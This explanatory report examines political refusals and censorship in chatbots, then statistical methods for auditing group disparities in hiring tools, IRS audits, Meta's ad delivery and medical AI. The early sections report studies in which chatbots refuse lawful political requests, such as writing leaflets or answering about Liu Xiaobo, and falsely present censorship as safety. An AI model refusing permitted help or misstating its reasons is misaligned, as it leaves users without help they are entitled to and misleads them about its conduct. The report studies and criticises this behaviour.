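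This is persuasive evidence that state media can tilt answers without anyone at the AI company intending it. It explains refusals less well, because the studies measured how favourable the answers were. The American models in Pan and Xu's study had presumably also been trained on censored Chinese text, yet they hardly ever refused. Censorship of the web may still make models avoid some subjects. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese, the standard script in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

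### Telling safety caution from political filtering

A model might refuse a dangerous political request, such as one for a post that urges violence against a minority, because of ordinary safety training rather than political censorship. In "Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?", Yadav and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half based on tweets that X had removed or withheld and half on subjects that are sensitive in China, adapted to other countries. GPT-4o then masked each prompt by reducing it to its topics and inserting them into a harmless question. A demand to expel all refugees might become "Can you answer questions about refugees and immigration?" If a model still refused, they counted the refusal as censorship.

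| Model | Refused the original prompt | Refused the masked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (a smaller version) | 25.8% | 11.8% |

The researchers conclude that Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1 actively censor. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is close to worthless because the model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 87% of the masked prompts. Its 26.7% refusal rate excludes those answers and so describes only the remaining 13%. The conclusion about DeepSeek R1 depends on counting only complete refusals. With partial refusals included, DeepSeek R1 declined 18% of the masked prompts and Llama 3.3 70B declined 21%, which reverses their order.

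The paper also interprets its own test in two incompatible ways. Its introduction treats a large drop in refusals after masking as a sign of censorship, on the assumption that only the political content had caused them. Its results section treats the refusals that remain after masking as censorship. Llama 3.3 70B, whose refusals almost disappeared, would be the most censored model on the first interpretation and the least censored on the second. The second makes more sense, because a model has little reason to refuse a harmless question. But few remaining refusals do not show that a model is uncensored. It may agree to answer questions about refugees and then refuse the first one, and masking removes the dangerous part of a request along with the political part.

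Liu and colleagues avoided most of these problems by changing only the place and keeping the task the same. A model trained to protect its users might still have an innocent reason to refuse, because organising a petition is riskier in Beijing than in Atlanta. This could account for some of the American models' refusals. It fits less well with the Chinese models' frequent refusals to help organise support for the government, though an unauthorised rally might be risky whatever its cause.

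Even a perfect test of this kind would show what triggers a refusal, but not why the developer's methods produced that trigger. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether refusals came from legal caution, side effects of safety training or gaps in the data. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's home region affects its training data, choice of languages and moderation policies all at once. Researchers can make some progress with open models by running them without the company's filters. If the refusals persist, they come from the model itself. To learn whether anyone intended them, researchers would need evidence from company documents and staff.

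A chatbot's own explanation is poor evidence of why it refused. When Noels and colleagues asked DeepSeek about Liu Xiaobo, it replied that it could not answer and that its makers had created it to be "helpful and harmless". This presents the refusal as a safety measure, although a short description of a dead Nobel laureate endangers nobody. Suzor reports in *An Export We Don't Want*, his account of the Oversight Board's tests, that models sometimes cited a policy against criticising any world leader, then readily criticised leaders of freer countries. A model generates its explanation as it does any other text, by producing words that fit the context, and it may have no record of the training that caused the refusal.

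### Declining to take sides

Chatbots also commonly decline to give political opinions or argue for one side, including in democracies. Developers have good reasons to train them this way. Waight and colleagues cite a growing body of research in which language models changed people's minds. A popular chatbot talks to millions of people who cannot see one another's conversations, so if it favoured a party, it could sway an election without anyone noticing. Companies also want customers of every political persuasion. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) writes that Anthropic promotes Claude as politically "even-handed" and reports a score of 94% on its own test.

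Treating both sides equally can help the stronger one. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write leaflets either for or against a president. The president has a press office and perhaps a state broadcaster, so the refusal hardly affects him. A student who wants to organise a protest may have no other help. Advice can have the same effect. Suzor reports that models often declined to say whether people should support or protest against a government. When they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting if the government was repressive, often because of the danger. This may be sound advice for one person, but if everyone receives it, the government benefits from having made protest dangerous. A balanced summary can also favour a state that has removed its critics' writing from the web.

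A company that tried to remedy this by making its chatbot favour the weaker side would have to decide which side that is, possibly under pressure from a government. Ball and Hackemann doubt that any single model can be neutral and would rather have many competing models with different leanings. This variety would help only people who know which model they are using and can switch.

The objection applies much more strongly to refusing help than to withholding an opinion. A chatbot can decline to say whom to vote for and still help any user write a lawful leaflet, just as a print shop can serve every party. Fear of mass persuasion may justify limits on generating thousands of tailored messages, but it is a weak reason to refuse to help one person write a leaflet.

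## Measuring group disparities in live decisions

An employer that rents a screening tool can rarely inspect the model or its training data, but it can count the people the tool selects. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 200 from group B apply to one company over a year. The tool selects 300 from group A and 42 from group B for interviews, so the selection rates are 30% and 21%.

### Selection rates and error rates

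The simplest measure of disparity is the difference between two groups' selection rates. The impact ratio instead divides group B's rate by the rate of the most favoured group, here group A.

difference = rate of A − rate of B = 30% − 21% = 9 percentage points

impact ratio = rate of B / rate of A = 21% / 30% = 0.70

The four-fifths rule, an EEOC guideline on employment, treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) notes that researchers now apply this rule well outside employment and commonly accept a difference of less than 10 points. The company fails the four-fifths rule but falls within the 10-point limit. Both tests are rules of thumb, and neither settles whether the tool is lawful, because the company may be able to justify the gap.

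The tests disagree because a ratio depends on how high the rates are. Selection rates of 90% and 81% also differ by 9 points, but their ratio is 0.90. The rejection rates for the same people are 10% and 19%, so group B is almost twice as likely to be rejected. An auditor therefore needs to decide in advance which result counts as favourable. In Narla's lending data, the models predicted default, so a ratio above 1 was unfavourable.

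Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were right. Suppose, for now, that the company knows which applicants could do the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 50 |
| Qualified and selected | 264 | 33 |
| Unqualified and selected | 36 | 9 |
| False negative rate (qualified people rejected / all qualified people) | 136 / 400 = 34% | 17 / 50 = 34% |
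| False positive rate (unqualified people selected / all unqualified people) | 36 / 600 = 6% | 9 / 150 = 6% |
| Share of selections that were right | 264 / 300 = 88% | 33 / 42 = 79% |

The tool has the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups. It still fails the four-fifths rule, and its selections are less reliable for group B.

Some tools also give each person a score that estimates their chance of being qualified. Such a score is calibrated if it means what it says in every group. Of the people in group B who score 80%, for example, 80% should turn out to be qualified, and the same should hold in group A:

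P(qualified | score = *s*, group) = *s*, for every score and every group

### Why the measures conflict

The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who are qualified, is 40% in group A and 25% in group B. To equalise the selection rates, the tool would have to select 60 people from group B. If it kept the false positive rate at 6%, only 9 of the 60 could be unqualified. The other 51 would have to be qualified, but group B has only 50 qualified applicants.

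The company could instead try to make selections equally reliable for both groups. If the tool still selected 33 qualified people in group B, it could select only four or five unqualified people from that group while keeping the share of correct selections at about 88%. The false positive rate for group B would then be about 3%, half of group A's.

These conflicts do not come from the particular numbers. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of selections that are right, *n* the false negative rate and *f* the false positive rate. Then

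*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *n*)

If two groups have the same *v* and *n* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one. Narla credits Chouldechova (2017) with proving that several fairness measures conflict in this way.

Calibrated scores create the same problem. Suppose another tool scores everyone it selects at 80% and everyone it rejects at 10%. With the same base rates, both scores can be accurate in each group only if the tool selects about 43% of group A and 21% of group B. It then rejects about 14% of the qualified people in group A and 31% of those in group B.

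Failing one measure therefore does not prove that a tool is unfair, and an operator can usually find some measure that its tool passes. The best measure depends on the harm in question. A qualified applicant has most reason to worry about the false negative rate, while a recruiter who reads the scores needs them to mean the same thing for everyone. All of the measures except selection rates also rely on a judgement of who was qualified. If past supervisors underrated group B, the 25% base rate is wrong, and equal error rates based on the same judgements are weak evidence that the tool is fair.

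### Large groups, small groups and chance

For last year's applicants, the gap was exactly 9 points. An interval is useful for a different question, which is whether the company's process would keep producing a gap with new applicants. The standard error measures how much the gap would vary by chance:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 9-point gap, from about 3 to 15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.53 to 0.93. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the tool selects group B less often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.80.

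If a subgroup of group B, such as women over 50, has 20 applicants and the tool selects 4, its selection rate is 20%, 10 points below group A's. The gap is slightly larger than before, but the interval runs from about −8 to 28 points. The data are therefore compatible with equal treatment, but also with a gap of 28 points, so the company cannot claim that they rule out discrimination. The impact ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83, which passes.

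The company would need about 150 applicants from the subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points. It could still detect an extreme rule with far fewer. If the tool selected none of the 20 women, a true selection rate of 30% would be very hard to believe, because it would produce that result less than once in 1,000 times.

Intersectional groups, which combine two or more characteristics, are usually small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,200 applicants would average 30 per combination, and some combinations would have only two or three. The company could combine several years of data, though it may have changed the tool during that time. It could also run matched-pair tests, which can include as many invented applicants as it likes.

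Small groups can also distort a comparison of many groups, since the highest and lowest rates often belong to groups with few members. Narla tested a method that sets a different threshold for each group, and it failed to reduce the disparity in 5 of 14 cases with large initial gaps. In all five, the method did reduce the disparity when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on separate data. Searching through many subgroups also creates false alarms.

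### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A real employer learns whether applicants were qualified only if it hires them, and often not until months later. The company has no evidence about the 158 people from group B whom its tool rejected, so the false negative rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of them was qualified, to 83%, if all of them were. Selection rates are available immediately, which is a good practical reason to monitor them first.

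The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a similar problem, because it usually discovers unpaid tax only in the returns it audits. It already suspected most of these returns, so the audits reveal little about other returns. Audits can also take years. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, therefore relied mainly on returns for 2014, the latest year for which they had nearly complete audit results.

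The IRS has a partial remedy that most employers lack, because it audits a random sample of returns each year, almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits to estimate how much tax different groups underreported. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used random audits to show that underreporting becomes more common as income rises, although the IRS had recently audited the lowest earners as often as the highest. An employer could similarly interview a few rejected applicants at random, but a lender would have to make some loans that it didn't expect to be repaid.

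Even a recorded outcome may be wrong. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that when taxpayers did not answer the IRS's letters, the IRS closed their audits as if it had confirmed an error. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it could choose people who are hard to reach by post over people who owe tax. GAO recommended calculating results without these cases, and still listed the recommendation as open in January 2025.

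### Gaps that reflect different applicants

Some gaps arise because the groups differ in ways that a good model should take into account. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that even the best possible predictor, with unlimited and representative data, generally performs unequally when the groups' circumstances differ.

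The researchers recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual breakdown by group. Suppose half of the company's applicants from group A have relevant experience, but only a fifth of those from group B do.

| | Experienced applicants selected | Inexperienced applicants selected | All applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 225 of 500 (45%) | 75 of 500 (15%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
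| **Group B** | 18 of 40 (45%) | 24 of 160 (15%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |

An auditor can reweight all 1,200 applicants so that experienced people carry a fifth of the weight, as they do in group B. The selection rate then becomes 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 15% = 21%, the same as group B's actual rate, so the difference in experience accounts for the whole gap.

The company still has to show that the job requires experience. If the job does not, the tool is doing what the diploma requirement did in *Griggs*. An auditor can also control for too many details. A tool that has no information about group membership gives the same score to applicants with the same details, so controlling for every detail it uses removes the gap in selection rates, however bad the tool is. Pfohl and colleagues similarly warn that their method may not distinguish a badly fitted model from a real difference between populations.

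In their tests on US census data, differences in people's recorded circumstances explained more of the racial gaps in model performance for predictions of high income than for predictions of enrolment in public health insurance. They also warn that unrepresentative data can invalidate the comparison. If a person's chance of being in the records depends on both their group and their outcome, a model that is accurate for everyone in the records can still be systematically wrong about people outside them.

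### Guessing group membership from names and addresses

All of these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group. When an organisation has no record of race, analysts often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to a racial group. Elzayn and colleagues used a version that adds first names.

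Suppose 12% of the population is Black, so the odds that a random person is Black are 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.136. If a person's surname is twice as common among Black people as among others, their first name three times and their address five times, then

odds = 0.136 × 2 × 3 × 5 ≈ 4.1, which is a probability of about 80%

Multiplying the clues assumes that they are independent of one another within each racial group, which Elzayn and colleagues concede is probably false. Even so, they found that the predictions matched self-reported race in North Carolina's voter records reasonably well.

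Accurate probabilities of group membership can still give a badly wrong estimate of a disparity. Suppose the company knows only where its applicants live. In the north it had 1,000 applicants, 10% of them from group B, and the tool selected 291 (29.1%). In the south it had 200 applicants, half of them from group B, and the tool selected 51 (25.5%).

One method weights people by their probabilities, so each northern applicant counts as one-tenth of a member of group B and nine-tenths of a member of group A:

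estimated rate for B = (0.1 × 291 + 0.5 × 51) / 200 = 27.3%

estimated rate for A = (0.9 × 291 + 0.5 × 51) / 1,000 = 28.7%

The method includes many people from group A in the estimate for group B, so the estimated gap is 1.4 points instead of 9, and the estimated impact ratio is 0.95 instead of 0.70.

A second method fits a straight line relating each area's selection rate to group B's share of its population. The selection rate is 3.6 points lower in the south, where group B's share is 40 points higher. Extending the line from a share of 0% to a share of 100% gives a gap of 9 points. That estimate is correct if the tool selects 30% of group A and 21% of group B in both areas. But the records would look the same if the tool favoured northern addresses and treated the two groups alike within each area, in which case the true gap would be only 1.4 points.

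Elzayn and colleagues worked out when the truth lies between the two estimates. Let *D* be the true difference in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. *Y* records whether the IRS audited a return, *B* whether the taxpayer is Black, and *b* the estimated probability that they are. With very large samples,

weighted estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

straight-line estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

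Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together; Var is variance, which measures spread; and E is an average. The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the straight-line estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them.

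To check this, the researchers used data on about 2.5 million taxpayers whom Treasury economists had matched to the North Carolina voter records. Both covariances were positive, and records from six other states gave similar results. Without an assumption like this, the bounds would have been too wide to show even whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

### Race and US tax audits

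Elzayn and colleagues applied both methods to about 148 million returns and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large given that the IRS audited about 0.5% of all returns. With so much data, chance hardly affects the result, and the 95% interval for the lower estimate is 0.81 to 0.82 percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing taxpayers' race, and more returns would not reduce it.

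Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. The dataset was also large enough to compare intersectional groups. Among unmarried men who claimed both the credit and dependents, the audit rate was more than 4 percentage points higher for Black men than for other men.

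Software selected most of these returns without using race. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported similar amounts, so differences in unpaid tax did not explain the gap. The researchers used the random audits to simulate different selection rules. Rules designed to find wrongly claimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others. Rules designed to find the most unpaid tax of any kind selected them less often, because the largest underreporters were disproportionately non-Black people with undeclared business income.

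As with the hospital risk score, much of the disparity came from the choice of what to predict. The remedy is less simple here because auditing business income costs more, though it would also recover more tax. Missing data may contribute too. The tax service's inspector general, TIGTA, reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS more often lacked records linking Black and Hispanic fathers to their children, which made their claims harder to confirm.

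The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. It introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and began 53% fewer EITC audits that year, down from 183,607 to 86,521. The drop probably spared many Black taxpayers an audit, but it does not show that selection became fairer. Halving every group's audit rate would halve the gap in percentage points, but Black claimants would still be more likely than others to be audited, and the ratio between the two rates would be unchanged.

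TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year, but said it was too early to report results from the new model. In January 2025, the Trump administration placed the Treasury's equity team on leave. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reported that the president's order against diversity programmes had probably stalled efforts to fix the bias. No later results appear to be public.

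### Meta's housing advertisements

Unlike the IRS, which measured its disparity after the fact, Meta built a system to measure and correct disparities while its ads were running. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged in 2022 that Meta's algorithms used protected characteristics to decide which Facebook users saw housing ads. Meta settled, paid the legal maximum penalty of $115,054, and agreed to build the system, which it calls the Variance Reduction System.

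Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. For each ad, the system compares the users who match the advertiser's criteria with the users who actually see the ad. It measures both audiences in impressions, which are individual showings of an ad. Meta's "variance" is not the usual statistical quantity:

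variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|

If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 62% of the actual audience, the variance is ½ × (12 + 12) = 12%, so the system would need to shift 12% of the impressions from women to men. It does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid in the auctions that decide which ad a user sees.

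The settlement required 91.7% of ads with at least 1,000 impressions to have a variance of 10% or less by sex, and 81.0% to meet the same limit by estimated race. Users report their own sex, but Meta infers race from surnames and postcodes with BISG. To protect privacy, it measures only a sample of the eligible audience and adds random noise to its measurements. The part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's race or sex.

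Noise of this kind has little effect on large totals but can make small ones useless. Suppose the company with the screening tool added noise that changed each count of selected applicants by up to 5. Group A's measured selection rate would stay between 29.5% and 30.5%, but the rate for the subgroup with 4 of 20 selected could appear to be anywhere from 0% to 45%.

Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, checked Meta's compliance by recalculating the results from totals that Meta supplied, and reported a difference of zero percent. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals, because Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent.

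Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads with and without the system. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement counts impressions rather than people, so Meta could in principle improve its figures by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users. It also counts every ad equally, so Meta could meet the targets by correcting mostly small campaigns.

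Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) makes a further criticism, shared by Imana and colleagues, that Meta could meet the targets by "leveling down". The company with the screening tool could do the same by selecting 210 people from group A instead of 300. Its impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0, but no more people in group B would get an interview. A monitor should therefore report how many people in each group benefit, as well as the gap. Meta could avoid levelling down, since Imana and colleagues tested a way of splitting an advertiser's budget that reached more people in every group, at lower cost than Meta's system.

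Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. According to the Justice Department, court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept to the targets since then.

### The privacy objection to collecting group data

Asking people which group they belong to would avoid most of the errors that come from guessing. But a record of people's race, religion or disability can leak, and the organisation holding it could use it to discriminate. Applicants may reasonably fear that an employer who asks about a disability will take the answer into account.

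Guessing does not fully answer this objection, because an organisation that estimates people's race from their names still creates sensitive records without asking them, and they have little chance to correct mistakes. Names and addresses are also almost useless for guessing some characteristics, such as most disabilities.

The objection is much stronger against giving group data to decision-makers than against measuring disparities. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched taxpayers to voter records in a separate, restricted environment and gave the other researchers anonymised results. An employer could let applicants volunteer their group data to an outside body that returns only totals. People who decline may differ from those who answer, but the employer can at least check whether the tool selects the two sets of applicants at different rates. For decisions about jobs, loans and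 benefits, the harm an undetected disparity could do seems serious enough to justify collecting data this way.

Applicants' privacy is hardest to protect in small groups. If a company reports that it selected none of its three applicants with a particular disability, anyone who knows one of them learns that this person was rejected. The company could withhold every count below 10, but its report would then also omit a subgroup in which it selected 4 of 20 applicants.

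## Detecting change over time and subgroups nobody listed

A company that compares selection rates once a year could reject people unfairly for most of that year before it noticed. It could check every week instead, but frequent checks produce false alarms. Suppose its screening tool treats two groups alike, and each week the company tests the new applicants' results at the usual 5% level, so a fair tool has a 5% chance of failing. If the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

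1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The company should expect two or three false alarms a year, and its staff may learn to ignore them. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, makes false alarms less frequent, but anyone who keeps testing for long enough will still almost certainly see one.

With a Bonferroni correction for 52 weekly tests, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%, but each test becomes much less sensitive, and the company has to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

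### Betting against the tool

A sequential test lets an auditor check after every decision without raising the stated false-alarm rate. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built one around an imaginary gambler who suspects that a tool is unfair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on pairs of applicants, one from each group, before learning the tool's decisions. After each pair,

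new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *λ*(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* is 1 if the tool selected the applicant from group A and 0 if not, and *b* is defined the same way for group B. The stake, *λ*, lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the gambler expects the tool to favour group A. With a stake of 0.2, the gambler's wealth rises by 20% when the tool selects only A's applicant, falls by 20% when it selects only B's, and otherwise stays the same.

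If the tool is fair, these wins and losses are equally likely, so the gambler's average wealth stays at 1 whatever the stakes. The auditor raises an alarm if wealth reaches 20. At most 5% of gamblers betting on fair tools can ever reach 20, because 5% of 20 is 1, and if more of them reached 20 and stopped there, their money alone would push the average above 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs and however often the auditor checks. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most *α*, the auditor sets the threshold at 1/*α*.

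An unfair tool makes the gambler richer, but slowly. With selection rates of 30% and 21%, the tool selects only A's applicant in about 24% of pairs and only B's in about 15%. The best constant stake is then about 0.23, and wealth typically reaches 20 after about 280 pairs. A company with 200 applicants a year from group B would wait about 17 months. In practice nobody knows the best stake in advance, so the method adjusts it after each result, which usually adds to the wait. Halving the gap roughly quadruples it. (Chugg and colleagues also describe a version that compares batches of unequal size, which would waste fewer applicants from the larger group.)

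An auditor who wants to ignore small gaps can subtract a tolerance from each bet's result and split the starting money equally between two gamblers, one betting in each direction. The time needed to detect a gap then depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance. A 9-point gap exceeds a 5-point tolerance by only 4 points, so it takes about five times as long to detect as it would with no tolerance.

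Chugg and colleagues compared betting with ordinary tests repeated on successive batches of credit, census and health insurance data. The repeated tests raised false alarms far more often than their stated rate unless they were corrected, and the corrected tests usually took longer than betting to detect an unfair model. Betting also kept to its stated false alarm rate when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. But Chugg and colleagues don't guarantee that betting will detect a gap that opens for a while and then closes.

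### Audits that end without a verdict

A betting test that raises no alarm does not show that a tool is fair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested a method that can also clear a model. The auditor submits one record at a time and compares how well a true gap of at most 5 points and a larger gap each fit the decisions so far. If the larger gap fits at least 16 times as well, the auditor declares a violation. If it fits only about a fifth as well, the auditor clears the model. An audit that reaches neither limit ends without a verdict after 4,000 queries, or sooner if the records run out.

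The researchers ran each audit 20 times to compare how models treated men and women. The models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and "selected" means that the model predicted an income above that. Each row of the table covers two models.

| What the auditor compared | True gap | Average number of queries | Runs with the right verdict | Runs with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone selected | 17 points | 191–215 | 100% | 0% |
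| Share of everyone selected | 9 points | 2,349–2,412 | 70–75% | 25–30% |
| Share of high earners selected | 8 points | 2,492–2,751 | 20–30% | 70–80% |
| Share of high earners selected | 1–2 points | 1,257–2,711 | 70–90% | 0–30% |

Most of those audits ended without a verdict, even though a gap of 8 points clearly exceeds the 5-point tolerance. A conventional test that used every available query got all of them right. The comparison favors the conventional test, because it used all 3,362 high earners in the pool, the same people the researchers had used to calculate the right answer.

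Seeing one model's raw scores reduced the number of queries an auditor needed to detect a 9-point gap from 2,349 to 708, but it did not help with the 8-point gaps among high earners. The betting threshold guarantees a particular error rate, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that their limits do. In two of 20 runs, their method wrongly failed a model whose gap was under 1 point.

### Adding up small gaps

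Factories have long used a simpler device, the cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, to detect machines that drift slowly out of adjustment. Each week the operator measures the gap between two groups, subtracts an allowance for gaps too small to matter, and adds the result to a running score that cannot fall below zero:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + gap − allowance)

The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. Suppose the allowance is 3 percentage points and the limit is 8.

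| Week | Gap | Gap minus allowance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The alarm comes in week five. A rule that reacted only to a weekly gap above 7 points would have missed the problem, because the gap never exceeded 6. Without the floor at zero, a tool that had been fair for a year would build up a large negative score and could then be unfair for months before the score became positive.

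Commercial tools often analyze each period separately. According to Narla, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures for each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert when the window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. If the weekly gap is 5 points with a margin of error of 6, no single week's data would rule out equal treatment, but ten such weeks combined would. A longer window would also detect the gap, but the alert would come later.

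The cumulative sum works badly when there are few applicants each week. A company with 1,200 applicants a year gets about four a week from group B, so selecting one more of them changes that group's rate by 25 points. With selection rates near 25%, an operator would need roughly 3,750 people from each group every week to keep chance variation in the weekly gap to about 1 point.

Small numbers are a bigger problem if the monitor ignores which group is ahead. Suppose the tool is fair but chance typically moves the weekly gap by 5 points in either direction. The gap then averages zero, but its size, ignoring direction, averages about 4 points. With an allowance of 3 points, the score would rise by about a point a week until it set off a false alarm. Running a separate monitor for each direction avoids this.

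Every cumulative-sum monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, so operators set the alarm threshold according to how often they can tolerate false alarms. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, class such monitors as heuristics rather than formal tests. They recommend the cumulative sum for detecting small, lasting changes and a Shewhart chart, which judges each measurement separately, for detecting sudden changes.

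### A monitor tested on eight sets of predictions

Narla adjusted models' thresholds separately for each group and evaluated 21 combinations of model and data, in areas from criminal justice to education. He added a cumulative-sum monitor with an allowance of 11 points and a limit of 10, then simulated a shift that gradually undid 60% of each model's correction.

The monitor flagged nine models within two steps of their release, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 10 points. A single measurement at release would also have found them. One of the nine, an income model, had a gap of 37 points, but excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced it to about 8.

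Five other models started with small gaps, and the monitor flagged them seven or eight steps into the shift. It never flagged the remaining seven models. Most of their gaps stayed small, but one education model's gap rose from 1 point to about 13 without exceeding the allowance long enough to set off the alarm.

The case for continuous monitoring therefore rests on the five models that met the standard and later failed it. All five used the same law school data, and Narla invented the shift, as he makes clear. The experiment shows that the monitor works as designed, but not how often real systems drift or how quickly an operator would find out.

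### How many labels a monitor needs

Measuring error rates, unlike selection rates, requires the true outcomes (labels), which can be slow and expensive to get in medicine. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US drug regulator had a plan for monitoring after release. They argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests whose own error rates are known.

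They propose looking first for a change in the data and, if there is one, for a drop in performance. The mix of patients may change, as when a hospital starts serving an older district. A disease may become more common, as flu does in winter. Or the link between symptoms and outcomes may change, perhaps because doctors adopt a new treatment. A hospital can detect a change in the mix of patients without labels, but an alarm does not mean anyone is worse off, since the model may work just as well for older patients.

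Testing a model's performance only after a test detects a change in the data reduces the number of labels needed. But if the data test misses a change, the performance test is never run. The researchers acknowledge that data tests are often weak when each patient's record contains many variables.

Detecting a change in a small group can require many labels. Suppose a model used to miss 10% of the patients in one group who had a disease, and now misses 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a hospital needs about 200 patients from that group who have the disease before the change, and another 200 after it. If 10% of the group's patients have the disease, the hospital must determine whether about 2,000 members of the group have it in each period. If the group makes up 5% of all patients, the hospital must see about 40,000 patients in each period to reach that number.

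Dolin and colleagues suggest that hospitals can save resources by concentrating their labelling on the most informative cases, or by using an earlier outcome as a substitute, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Hospitals need to choose substitutes carefully, because a monitor that relied on medical costs would have repeated the mistake in the US hospital score.

The paper presents an argument and methods to support it, but does not show that hospitals that adopted the methods harmed fewer patients. Its case against current practice is still convincing, because occasional checks of average accuracy can go a long time without detecting a drop in accuracy for a small group.

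### When the owner updates the model

A betting test remains valid if the owner replaces the model halfway through, but an alarm then means only that at least one version was unfair. Restarting the test with each version would show more clearly which one was unfair. But with a new version every month, a year of fresh tests at 5% each would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The company that needs about 280 pairs to detect its 9-point gap would also have replaced the model many times before any of these tests was likely to detect the gap.

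In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask instead which updates a model's owner can make without changing the gap in selection rates. An earlier approach required new versions to give the same answers on the auditor's test cases. With enough cases to prevent cheating, that requirement ruled out almost any real change to the model. In Ajarra and Basu's approach, the owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it might switch to, and the auditor uses labelled decisions from the current model to find which of those models would keep the gap the same.

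For a finite list of *N* possible models, the number of labelled cases that is enough grows in proportion to

(1 / *ε*²) × ln(8*N* / *δ*)

where *ε* is the acceptable error in the gap and *δ* the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Halving the error quadruples the number of cases. Lengthening the list matters much less. With *δ* at 5%, going from a thousand possible models to a million raises the requirement by just under 60%. But if the owner may switch to models of unlimited complexity, no number of cases is enough.

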